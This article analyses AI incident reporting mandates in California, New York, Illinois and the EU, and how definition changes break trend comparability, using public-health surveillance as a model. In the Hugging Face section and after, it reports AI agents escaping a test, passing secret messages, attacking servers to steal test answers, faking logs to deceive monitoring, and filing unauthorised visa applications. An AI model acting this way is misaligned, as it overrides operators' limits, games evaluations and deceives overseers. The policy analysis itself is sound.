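# Mandatory AI incident reporting: keeping trends comparable when reporting begins and definitions change

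## How an event becomes a number in an incident series

An AI incident reporting mandate legally requires named parties, usually the companies that develop or deploy AI systems, to tell a public authority when those systems cause harm or come close to it. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such mandates. Each filing is an incident report. An authority that counts the reports each year gets an incident series, and people will read a rising series as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

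*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that raw incident counts mix together: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same list. Both papers borrow their remedy from public health, where agencies have long tracked trends using case reports they know are incomplete. Epidemiologists call this surveillance, meaning the continuous collection and analysis of data on a kind of event so that someone can act on it.

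### Five steps

In an invented example, an AI agent that manages orders for a hospital pharmacy enters the wrong strength of a drug on 3 March, and a patient who receives it ends up in intensive care. The event date is 3 March.

Next, someone has to notice the error. A pharmacist may catch it that night, or nobody may connect the patient's collapse with the software until an audit in June. The detection date is the day of discovery. Even where computers log everything, detection often depends on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The signs of one incident can also be split among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the firm that built the product, so that none of them sees the whole.

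In the third step, someone at the company, perhaps an engineer with a lawyer, compares the facts with the case definition, the written rule for which events count and what evidence is needed. Two careful firms could disagree about whether the agent or the nurse who never checked the label caused the injury.

The company may then file a report. The report date is the day the authority hears of the event. A legal duty does not guarantee a filing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions.

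Finally, the authority has to choose a unit to count. If the hospital and the developer both file, there are two reports of one event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media coverage, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to Abraham and colleagues. One entry can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the same database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The estimate rose so much because a few of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

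The authority must also choose which date to sort incidents by. For self-driving vehicle incidents in the database, Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. With a delay that long, an event in September counts toward the following year's total if the authority sorts by report date.

### The count as a product

The steps multiply:

**expected count = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share detected × share judged reportable × share filed**

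Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or hours of work by AI agents. An event is anything that meets the case definition, whether or not anyone notices it. A wider definition therefore raises the second factor even when the systems haven't changed. The last three factors multiplied together give completeness, the share of events that somebody reports.

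Epidemiologists routinely adjust reported case counts for the infections that go unreported. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives a worked example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those seek care, and the notification system records 55% of those who seek care. About 30% of infections reach the statistics, so an analyst multiplies the reported figure by 3.4 to estimate the true one.

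The formula assumes that the authority counts each event once and excludes anything outside the definition. Real systems let in some false cases. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, written by German, Lee and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses the term "predictive value positive" for the share of reported cases that are genuine. If that share is 75% and the authority removes no false cases, the published count is the product above divided by 0.75.

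The invented numbers in the table show how easily this can lead to misreading. The first row is a starting year with 20 reports, and each of the other rows is a possible second year with 60.

| | Agent hours (millions) | Events per million hours | Events | Detected | Judged reportable | Filed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 20 | 200 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Better detection and filing | 10 | 20 | 200 | 75% | 50% | 80% | 60 |
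| More use | 30 | 20 | 600 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60 |
| More dangerous systems | 10 | 60 | 600 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60 |
| Safer systems, more use, better filing | 30 | 10 | 300 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 60 |

The rate of events stays the same in two of these second years and halves in the last one. A reader who sees only the figures 20 and 60 cannot tell the rows apart.

### Counts, rates and trends

A count is the number of events or reports in a period. A rate divides that number by exposure, and a trend is the direction in which a count or rate moves over several periods. The difference between counts and rates matters when the groups or years being compared differ in size. CDC's *Lesson 1* points out that Delaware had a higher birth rate than Pennsylvania in 2003 (13.8 versus 11.4 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44), even though Pennsylvania had more than twelve times as many births.

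For AI, the divisor is often missing. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, data on deployment and use either do not exist or remain private. Abraham and colleagues had a good measure for self-driving cars, the autonomous miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes, they used the stars given to eight popular software repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, discounted with a half-life of 24 months. Stars track interest among programmers rather than the number of people making fake videos. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts give no estimate of exposure or harm when the plausible values span more than a factor of a hundred.

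Even perfect exposure data would solve only part of the problem. In the table's second row, reports per million agent hours rise from 2 to 6 while events per million hours stay at 20. The reason is easy to see if one divides one year's formula by another's:

**ratio of counts = ratio of exposures × ratio of event rates × ratio of completeness**

If completeness is the same in both years, its ratio is 1 and it does not affect the trend, however low it is. This is why German and colleagues write that a system which misses many cases is still useful for trends "as long as the sensitivity remains reasonably constant over time" (at the level of single cases, they use "sensitivity" to mean completeness). A rise in completeness from 10% to 30%, as in the second row, triples the count by itself.

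### What a case definition is for

The CDC describes its surveillance case definitions as uniform criteria that let officials classify and count cases consistently across jurisdictions, and says doctors should not use them to diagnose or treat patients. A doctor may rightly start treatment on a suspicion, and officials may rightly leave the same patient out of the national figures because nobody ran the laboratory test that the definition requires.

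AI companies are in much the same position. An engineer who finds that an agent has deleted a customer's files will want to repair the fault whether or not the loss meets a legal threshold. The regulator needs every firm to classify similar events the same way from year to year, so a crude rule that everyone applies identically can serve it better than a subtle one.

Health officials may record "any generalized rash illness of acute onset" as a suspected case of rubella. This loose definition, which epidemiologists call sensitive, includes nearly every true case, but also many cases of measles, chickenpox and drug allergy. A stricter definition that requires laboratory proof, which they call specific, excludes those other conditions but misses rubella patients who weren't tested.

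The count also depends on how the authority gathers reports. In passive surveillance, as Oregon State University's *Surveillance* explains, officials wait for reports from doctors, laboratories and others legally required to send them. In active surveillance, officials ask for the reports. Bommasani and colleagues expect the AI incident reporting systems they recommend to be cheap to run, partly because the systems are passive. Active surveillance finds more cases. In Kentucky in 1983, according to German and colleagues, soliciting hepatitis A reports turned up nine cases that the passive system would have missed, at a cost of about $4,300. But switching from passive to active surveillance breaks the comparison with earlier years. CDC's *Lesson 5*, part of an introductory epidemiology course, lists such a switch first among the causes of false rises and falls. The list also includes changed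 definitions, new tests, greater awareness of the duty to report and reports that arrive in batches.

### Two uses of one mandate

Governments want mandatory reporting to help them respond quickly to single events and measure incidents over time. One filing can be enough for them to stop the harm, warn other firms and open an investigation, as a single case of botulism is enough for a health department to act. Measurement depends little on any single filing, but it requires this year's filings to have been produced in the same way as last year's.

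Responding to incidents requires faster reporting than tracking trends. CDC's *Lesson 5* notes that officials need to know of a hepatitis A case within a week to prevent further spread, whereas a year may be soon enough for tracking colon cancer. A rule written for response will therefore require early reports based on limited evidence, and some of the reported events will turn out not to meet the definition. If the authority counts every report on arrival, the series will rise and fall with how nervous firms are about possible incidents. If it waits for proof, the series will include fewer events that don't meet the definition, but the warning will come too late to help anyone.

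Public health officials usually treat an apparent increase as real "until proven otherwise", as CDC puts it, because their first duty is to protect people. Someone about to publish a trend should instead presume that an apparent increase is not real until the evidence shows that it is.

The needs of incident response and measurement conflict most sharply when definitions change. Bommasani and colleagues advise regulators to begin with a narrow set of reportable harms and revise the criteria as reports reveal new risks. This helps regulators respond, but each revision creates a series break, a date across which counts cannot be compared without adjustment. Freezing the definition to protect the series would do more harm, because firms would have no duty to report hazards that nobody foresaw when drafting it. More complete reporting creates a similar conflict. If the share of dangerous events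 reported rises from 10% to 30%, the authority hears of three times as many, which helps it respond but, as the table shows, puts a threefold error in an uncorrected trend.

Public health has a partial solution. CDC has asked state health departments to submit provisional cases promptly and update the records when laboratory results and other details arrive. The same report can then guide the immediate response and, once the case has its final classification, be used for measurement, provided that the authority publishes provisional and final cases separately. AI regulators have not yet settled what incident reports are for. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on whether reports should support a full analysis of causes or only flag events that deserve an investigation.

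### Where the comparison with disease is weak

Mengesha and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size, and that in both cases exposure is hard to measure and reporting is patchy. This justifies borrowing the formula, but some of what public health has built around it applies less well to AI.

Unlike a doctor reporting a case of measles, an AI developer that reports an incident is often reporting on its own product, and it holds most of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. They lack the activity logs and system details that an investigator needs, which developers and deployers can collect for their own systems. One company may therefore detect, judge and file its own incidents, and a lawsuit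 or a change of management could alter how it does all three at once. When only the developer saw an event, outsiders also have no second register to check against. Comparing registers can help estimate how many cases go unreported. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* (Fastl, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) compared three overlapping case registers as one step in estimating that the 280 cases reported in 2017 represented about 2,674 actual cases.

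Linked events are a harder problem. Infections also cluster, but a pathogen has to spread from host to host, while a faulty model update can reach every customer on the same afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a failure that recurs, or that one model causes across many deployments, is one incident or many. Failures can also be linked across companies. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safeguards, carried over from one language model to many others. The choice of unit affects how much an analyst can infer from a change in the total. If 60 reports a year come from 60 independent events, chance alone will typically move the total by about 8, the square root of 60. If they come in batches of ten, each from one fault, chance will typically move it by about 24. A rise from 60 to 80 would deserve attention in the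 first case but very little in the second.

The technology also changes within months. CDC updates its disease definitions every year, and it revised its definition of SARS, then a new disease, several times between March and June 2003. Definitions of AI incidents may need such frequent revision for a long time. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification by type of technology from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". They worry about "continual revision that breaks comparability over time". The unit of exposure changes too, since an hour of agent work may involve many more actions, and riskier ones, than it did a year earlier.

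The California and New York laws cover what Mengesha and colleagues call "a handful of frontier AI developers", so a change in one firm's reporting can noticeably shift the total. In a national disease count, differences in how thousands of clinics report tend to average out. But if five AI firms file 12 reports each and one doubles its filings after hiring a more cautious lawyer, the total rises by 20%. Small numbers also make it harder to publish details without identifying those involved. German and colleagues warn that details about a small number of cases can identify an unnamed patient, and a breakdown of five firms' incidents could identify a company just as easily. One advantage of having so few firms is that an AI regulator could call all of them. When Vermont tried active surveillance, its health department telephoned only a sample of physician practices each week.

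## What AI developers must report, and which rules may change

In December 2026, two AI incident reporting mandates are in force across the European Union and the American states. California's began on 1 January 2026, and the EU's covers the most powerful general-purpose models. New York's starts on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a mandate, but lawyers give different start dates for it. The EU has postponed the rules that a second European mandate depends on.

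### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train frontier models. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the law binds only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but the duty to report incidents binds every frontier developer. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

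- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour

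To count as "catastrophic," a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three state laws. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

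The first three kinds of incident all require actual harm. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists amendments to the bill that narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The pharmacy error in the invented example would probably not be included in California's count. It affected one patient, far fewer than 50, so it would count only if the developer treated a wrong drug strength as a loss of control of the model, and most engineers would call it a mistake instead.

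A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Neither deadline limits the time between the event and its discovery, so a company that takes eight months to notice an incident still meets the deadline if it files within 15 days of noticing.

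The statute's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the form to collect four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Unless Cal OES adds the detection date, the forms won't show how long incidents went unnoticed. The stated reasons could later help analysts check whether an old incident would also meet a new definition. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to.

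From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The annual report therefore groups incidents by review date, which is separate from the event, detection and report dates. If a developer reports an incident in December and officials review it in February, the incident belongs to the following year's summary.

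Members of the public can also file reports through the Cal OES portal for the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, so the number of reviewed reports could rise just because the office hired more staff. Outsiders will have trouble checking whether this happened, since the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Cal OES could avoid much of the confusion by publishing separate totals for developers and the public, sorted by event date.

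The January summary should give the first official figure. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### New York and Illinois

Latham & Watkins find that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Both allow 72 hours for a report, where California allows 15 days, and both keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

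The reporting periods may also start at different moments. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. California's 15 days start at discovery. A company with a strong suspicion may have to file in Illinois while it is still investigating for California, and some of those early filings will describe events that turn out not to qualify. Illinois could therefore report a higher count even with nearly identical definitions.

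Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duty begins. Wilson Sonsini says most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the requirements for safety frameworks and audits following later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes incident reporting in a list of duties introduced by the words "beginning January 1, 2028". The earlier date seems more likely, because Latham & Watkins attaches the 2028 date only to frameworks and audits. But if some developers start reporting in 2027 and others wait until 2028, the count will jump in the second year because lawyers disagreed about the start date. The state could prevent this by announcing the date.

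All three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A major developer may therefore have to report the same incident to all three states. Anyone who adds the state totals will count that incident three times, unless the states give each incident a shared identifier.

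### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the European mandate covers more models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and other developers have signed, adds fixed deadlines. For example, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it injured nobody.

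Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies instead to providers of high-risk AI systems. They must report a malfunction or other incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after they or the organisation using the system become aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

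Providers report incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred, and those authorities notify the Commission. Article 73 of the AI Act does not require anyone to publish a count. It also excludes many injuries, because providers of AI in medical devices, and of some systems already subject to an equivalent reporting duty, have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under it. If a medical AI injures a patient, the injury should appear in the statistics on medical devices instead. A change to one of those other reporting laws could move incidents into or out of the AI statistics even if the AI Act stayed the same.

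Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has since moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Because Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems, it should apply to nobody until the rules that define those systems take effect, regardless of its own start date. Reporting will therefore start in two stages, and the second will add a new group of systems to the count eight months after the first.

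The Act told the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared almost eight weeks after that date and invited comments until November. The draft clarifies definitions, gives examples and explains how the duty relates to other reporting laws. What companies must report depends heavily on how broadly "indirectly" is interpreted, such as whether it covers a rejected job applicant's later illness. The Commission must also reassess the guidance regularly. A new example could change what companies report even if the law stays the same, so statisticians would need to treat each revision as a possible break in the series.

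| Mandate | Covers | Ordinary deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
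| EU, Article 73 | High-risk systems | 15 days from awareness | In practice, December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to reach the internet without permission. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to the test.

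Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is easy to follow for the first three kinds of critical safety incident, because there were no reported injuries and nothing near a billion dollars of damage. The fourth kind is less clear. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. A test of hacking skill is also not obviously an evaluation designed to provoke deception.

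Careful people could disagree about the remaining condition, that the behaviour show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings in late August. A different official who had those findings might have reached the opposite conclusion under the same law.

If the incident had been reportable, the parties might also have argued about when the 15 days began. The outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

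OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The incident may not have met the European definition, since a company under public scrutiny may well notify to be safe. But if the AI Office counts the notifications it receives, the incident is in the European series for 2026 and absent from the Californian one, even though OpenAI has its headquarters in California.

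The same gap affects other cases. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The first annual summary in January could therefore show few incidents or none for a year in which the state believes there were dozens, mostly because of the law's definition.

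### The federal guidance

The United States has no federal mandate to report AI incidents. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The document uses the current administration's term for such AI, "super intelligence". It covers preparation, detection, response and recovery as well as reporting, and includes two definitions that the state laws lack.

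A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. It can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another episode that probably does too. An Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there.

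The federal definition of a control incident overlaps with California's category but is not simply a wider version of it, so neither count can substitute for the other. The federal definition leaves out actions that a hostile person directed, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. If a terrorist used a model's expert advice to build a weapon that killed 60 people, California would count a critical safety incident, but the event would not be a control incident, because the model did as its user asked.

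A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This differs from the usual meaning of near miss, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives as an event that could have led to real-world harm but did not. If an agent escapes its test environment and damages nothing, the escape is an incident under the federal guidance but a near miss under the paper's definition. An agent that only probes the boundaries of its environment might count as a near miss under the guidance but not under the paper's definition. The paper also found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Anyone who combines figures from different sources will have to check which meaning each source used.

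The guidance advises each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents, and it leaves common severity scores to future work. Two companies could therefore define "significant" very differently. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies, but how much they receive will depend on organisations' willingness to share.

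The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing the process. NIST's slides for a May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of an authority about a qualifying incident. The federal channel is still closer to continuous exchange. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, according to its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), so federal terms may change again before any mandate uses them.

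Hoefer gives another case that shows why a future federal form should collect more than one date. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected in late September and reported to the police in early October. The company would probably have met a 15-day limit that ran from discovery, like California's, though the police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

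### Proposals to widen the mandates

OpenAI was among the first to ask for a wider law after the Hugging Face attack. In August it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had previously opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The state followed in September, when the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requested recommendations on, among other things, updating the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those recently reported. According to the Governor's announcement, the resulting expert report, published on 18 November, recommends expanded incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. If the state widened the definition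 and also extended the reporting duty to all AI companies, it would be hard to tell which change had raised the number of reported incidents.

GovAI's brief proposes extending mandates to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent, and trial "safe harbor" arrangements that reward candid, early reports. The brief argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, company disclosures, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had mandates. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

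There are reasonable objections to a broad or complicated definition of a reportable incident. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. A proposal in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares the problem to one that a company's security team faces. A definition that is too wide gives the team needless work, and a complicated one delays the decision on whether an event counts while the attack continues.

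*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that mandated transparency is better than prescriptive rules because AI changes faster than such rules can. The same reasoning could apply to definitions, since a detailed list of loss-of-control behaviours drawn from the incidents of 2026 might look dated by 2028.

Legal liability may be the most practical worry. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Wider mandates would require more such reports. GovAI's safe harbour is an attempt to address this worry, but it is a pilot, and its effect on candour is still unknown.

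Near misses are also hard to measure consistently. They leave no victim to report them, so detecting them depends almost entirely on the developer's monitoring. Better monitoring across the industry would therefore raise the number of reported near misses and make safety appear to worsen.

A worse problem with the present definition is that it may yield too few reports to show any trend. If California receives two independent reports a year on average, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year out of seven, and nobody could tell such a year from a real doubling of risk. A wider definition would cover more events, including many that count even if nobody has been hurt.

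The case for widening the definition looks stronger, provided that Cal OES keeps reporting the old kinds of incident separately. There is also an argument for widening it soon, while only one earlier year of California's figures would become hard to compare. But if the old definition yields no incidents for 2026, the state couldn't use a comparability ratio to adjust that year's figure, because calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. It would have to reclassify the incidents themselves under the new definition.

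### Dates on which the counts may break

| When | Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York's mandate begins, and probably Illinois' | New series start, and California's may rise as well |
| 2027 or January 2028 | California widens its definition, if the Legislature agrees | A break in California's series |
| December 2027 | EU rules start for high-risk systems listed by use | The Article 73 series starts |
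| August 2028 | EU rules start for AI in regulated products | A break in the Article 73 series |
| No date set | California accepts a federal rule as equivalent | Reports may leave California's series |
| No date set | Federal reporting becomes mandatory | A launch effect in the federal count |

The start of mandatory reporting in New York could raise California's count even though California's law stays the same. A company that trains staff and sets up an internal process to meet New York's 72-hour deadline will probably catch and file more incidents everywhere. The increase may appear in California's second annual summary.

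California's own change has no fixed date yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). An ordinary statute passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, while an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote, would take effect immediately. The slower route is better for measurement because if the definition changed in mid-2027, the next annual summary would combine months counted under both definitions, unless Cal OES split the total.

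A less visible break could come from a provision that lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state's reporting rules. A developer may then comply with California's law by following the federal document, which need not require any report to California. That developer's incidents could disappear from the state count even though they were still happening. Each developer can choose this route and later reverse the choice, so developers could leave and rejoin the series at different times. The October guidance is a type of document that could qualify, but Cal OES would first have to find its reporting standards substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Latham & Watkins note that Illinois has a similar provision. To keep the series usable, each state would need to publish how many developers had switched and ask for copies of their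 federal reports.

Coverage will also grow without any new rule. A handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts cited by Crowell & Moring project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If every model had the same yearly chance of an incident, the expected count would rise almost sevenfold from 2027 to 2030 without any model becoming more dangerous. Publishing the number of covered models beside the number of incidents would help a little, though it would count a model that is never released the same as one that serves hundreds of millions of people.

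## What happens to a count when the case definition changes

A regulator that widens a case definition expects the count to rise. What the revision changed determines how far the count rises, how long the surge lasts and whether anyone can recover the old series afterwards. Revisions to the definitions of three diseases had very different effects. In 1993 the United States added an earlier stage of disease to its definition of AIDS. In 2022 it reduced the evidence required for Lyme disease, but only in some states. China rewrote its definition of COVID-19 several times during the first wave of the epidemic in early 2020.

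### AIDS in 1993: counting people earlier

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys the CD4 cells the immune system depends on. Before 1993, American health departments counted an infected adult as an AIDS case once a doctor had diagnosed one of 23 listed conditions, mostly infections and cancers that take hold when immunity fails. Better treatment was making the list a poorer guide to how many people were severely affected. Castro, Ward and colleagues explain in *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection* that drugs had slowed the rate at which infected people developed these conditions. The share of gay and bisexual men with AIDS who had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the most common serious infection on the list, fell from 62% in 1988 to 46% in 1990.

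From 1 January 1993, CDC also counted as an AIDS case any adult or adolescent with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood. It added three illnesses to the definition too (pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer), but these raised the total much less.

Reported AIDS cases rose 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults*. The conditions added to the case definition accounted for 55,432 of the 1993 reports, or 54%. Of these, 50,061 qualified only because of a low blood count.

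The surge was strongest in the first quarter, when health departments reported 33,875 cases, 178% more than a year earlier. In the fourth quarter they reported 18,957, 67% more than a year earlier. Many of the extra reports were a launch backlog, meaning old events that a new mandate or a wider definition has made reportable. In 1993, 56% of reported cases came from diagnoses made in earlier years, compared with 42% in 1992. Applying these percentages to each year's total gives about 58,000 old diagnoses in 1993 and 21,000 in 1992, so old diagnoses made up roughly two-thirds of the increase.

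Counting cases by date of diagnosis would have removed the backlog from the 1993 figure but would not have made it comparable with earlier years. Cases diagnosed and reported within the same year still rose about 60%, from roughly 28,400 to 45,500, because the definition now covered more people.

CDC had expected the surge to fade. Castro and colleagues forecast a rise of about 75% in 1993 and a much smaller effect in later years, and Karon and colleagues put the effect in 1994 at under 20%. The surge fades mainly because each patient is counted only once. Most people with a very low CD4 count would have developed a listed illness eventually, so the new criterion mostly brought their reports forward. In the first year, health departments report the people they would have reported anyway, plus many they would otherwise have reported later. Once they have reported this backlog, the yearly total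 falls towards the number of people who newly qualify each year.

Reports rose in the first year, as forecast, but by more than expected. CDC attributes the larger rise to how quickly many health departments adopted the new criteria. The effect also lasted longer than expected. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* gives 63,101 reports for the first nine months of 1994, well below the 88,075 for the same months of 1993 but still 74% above the 36,333 for those months of 1992.

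The size of the jump also varied between groups. Reports rose by 189% among people with haemophilia, the largest rise in any exposure group, although new infections among them had been rare since 1985. CDC suggests this was because doctors were testing and monitoring these patients unusually closely. Reports rose by 151% among women and 105% among men. The added criteria accounted for 35% of reports in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado, so a single national correction factor would have been wrong for nearly every group and state.

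### Why dropping the new categories did not restore the old series

One way to keep the count comparable is to exclude reports based on the added conditions. For AIDS in 1993, this leaves 48,068 cases, 2% fewer than in 1992. CDC warned that this figure was "not a precise measure" of how many cases would have been reported under the old definition.

A new definition changes what people record. Before 1993, according to *Improving the Representativeness of Behavioral and Clinical Surveillance for Persons with HIV*, records of the listed illnesses were quite complete because nobody could report a case without at least one of them. After the revision, a blood count was enough to report a case.

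A hypothetical patient's CD4 count falls to 150 in March, and she develops *Pneumocystis* pneumonia in November. Under the old definition, she enters the series in November. Under the new one, her clinic reports her in March, and the health department never learns of the pneumonia unless somebody updates the record. If nobody does, an analyst who excludes the new categories removes her from the series, even though she meets the old definition.

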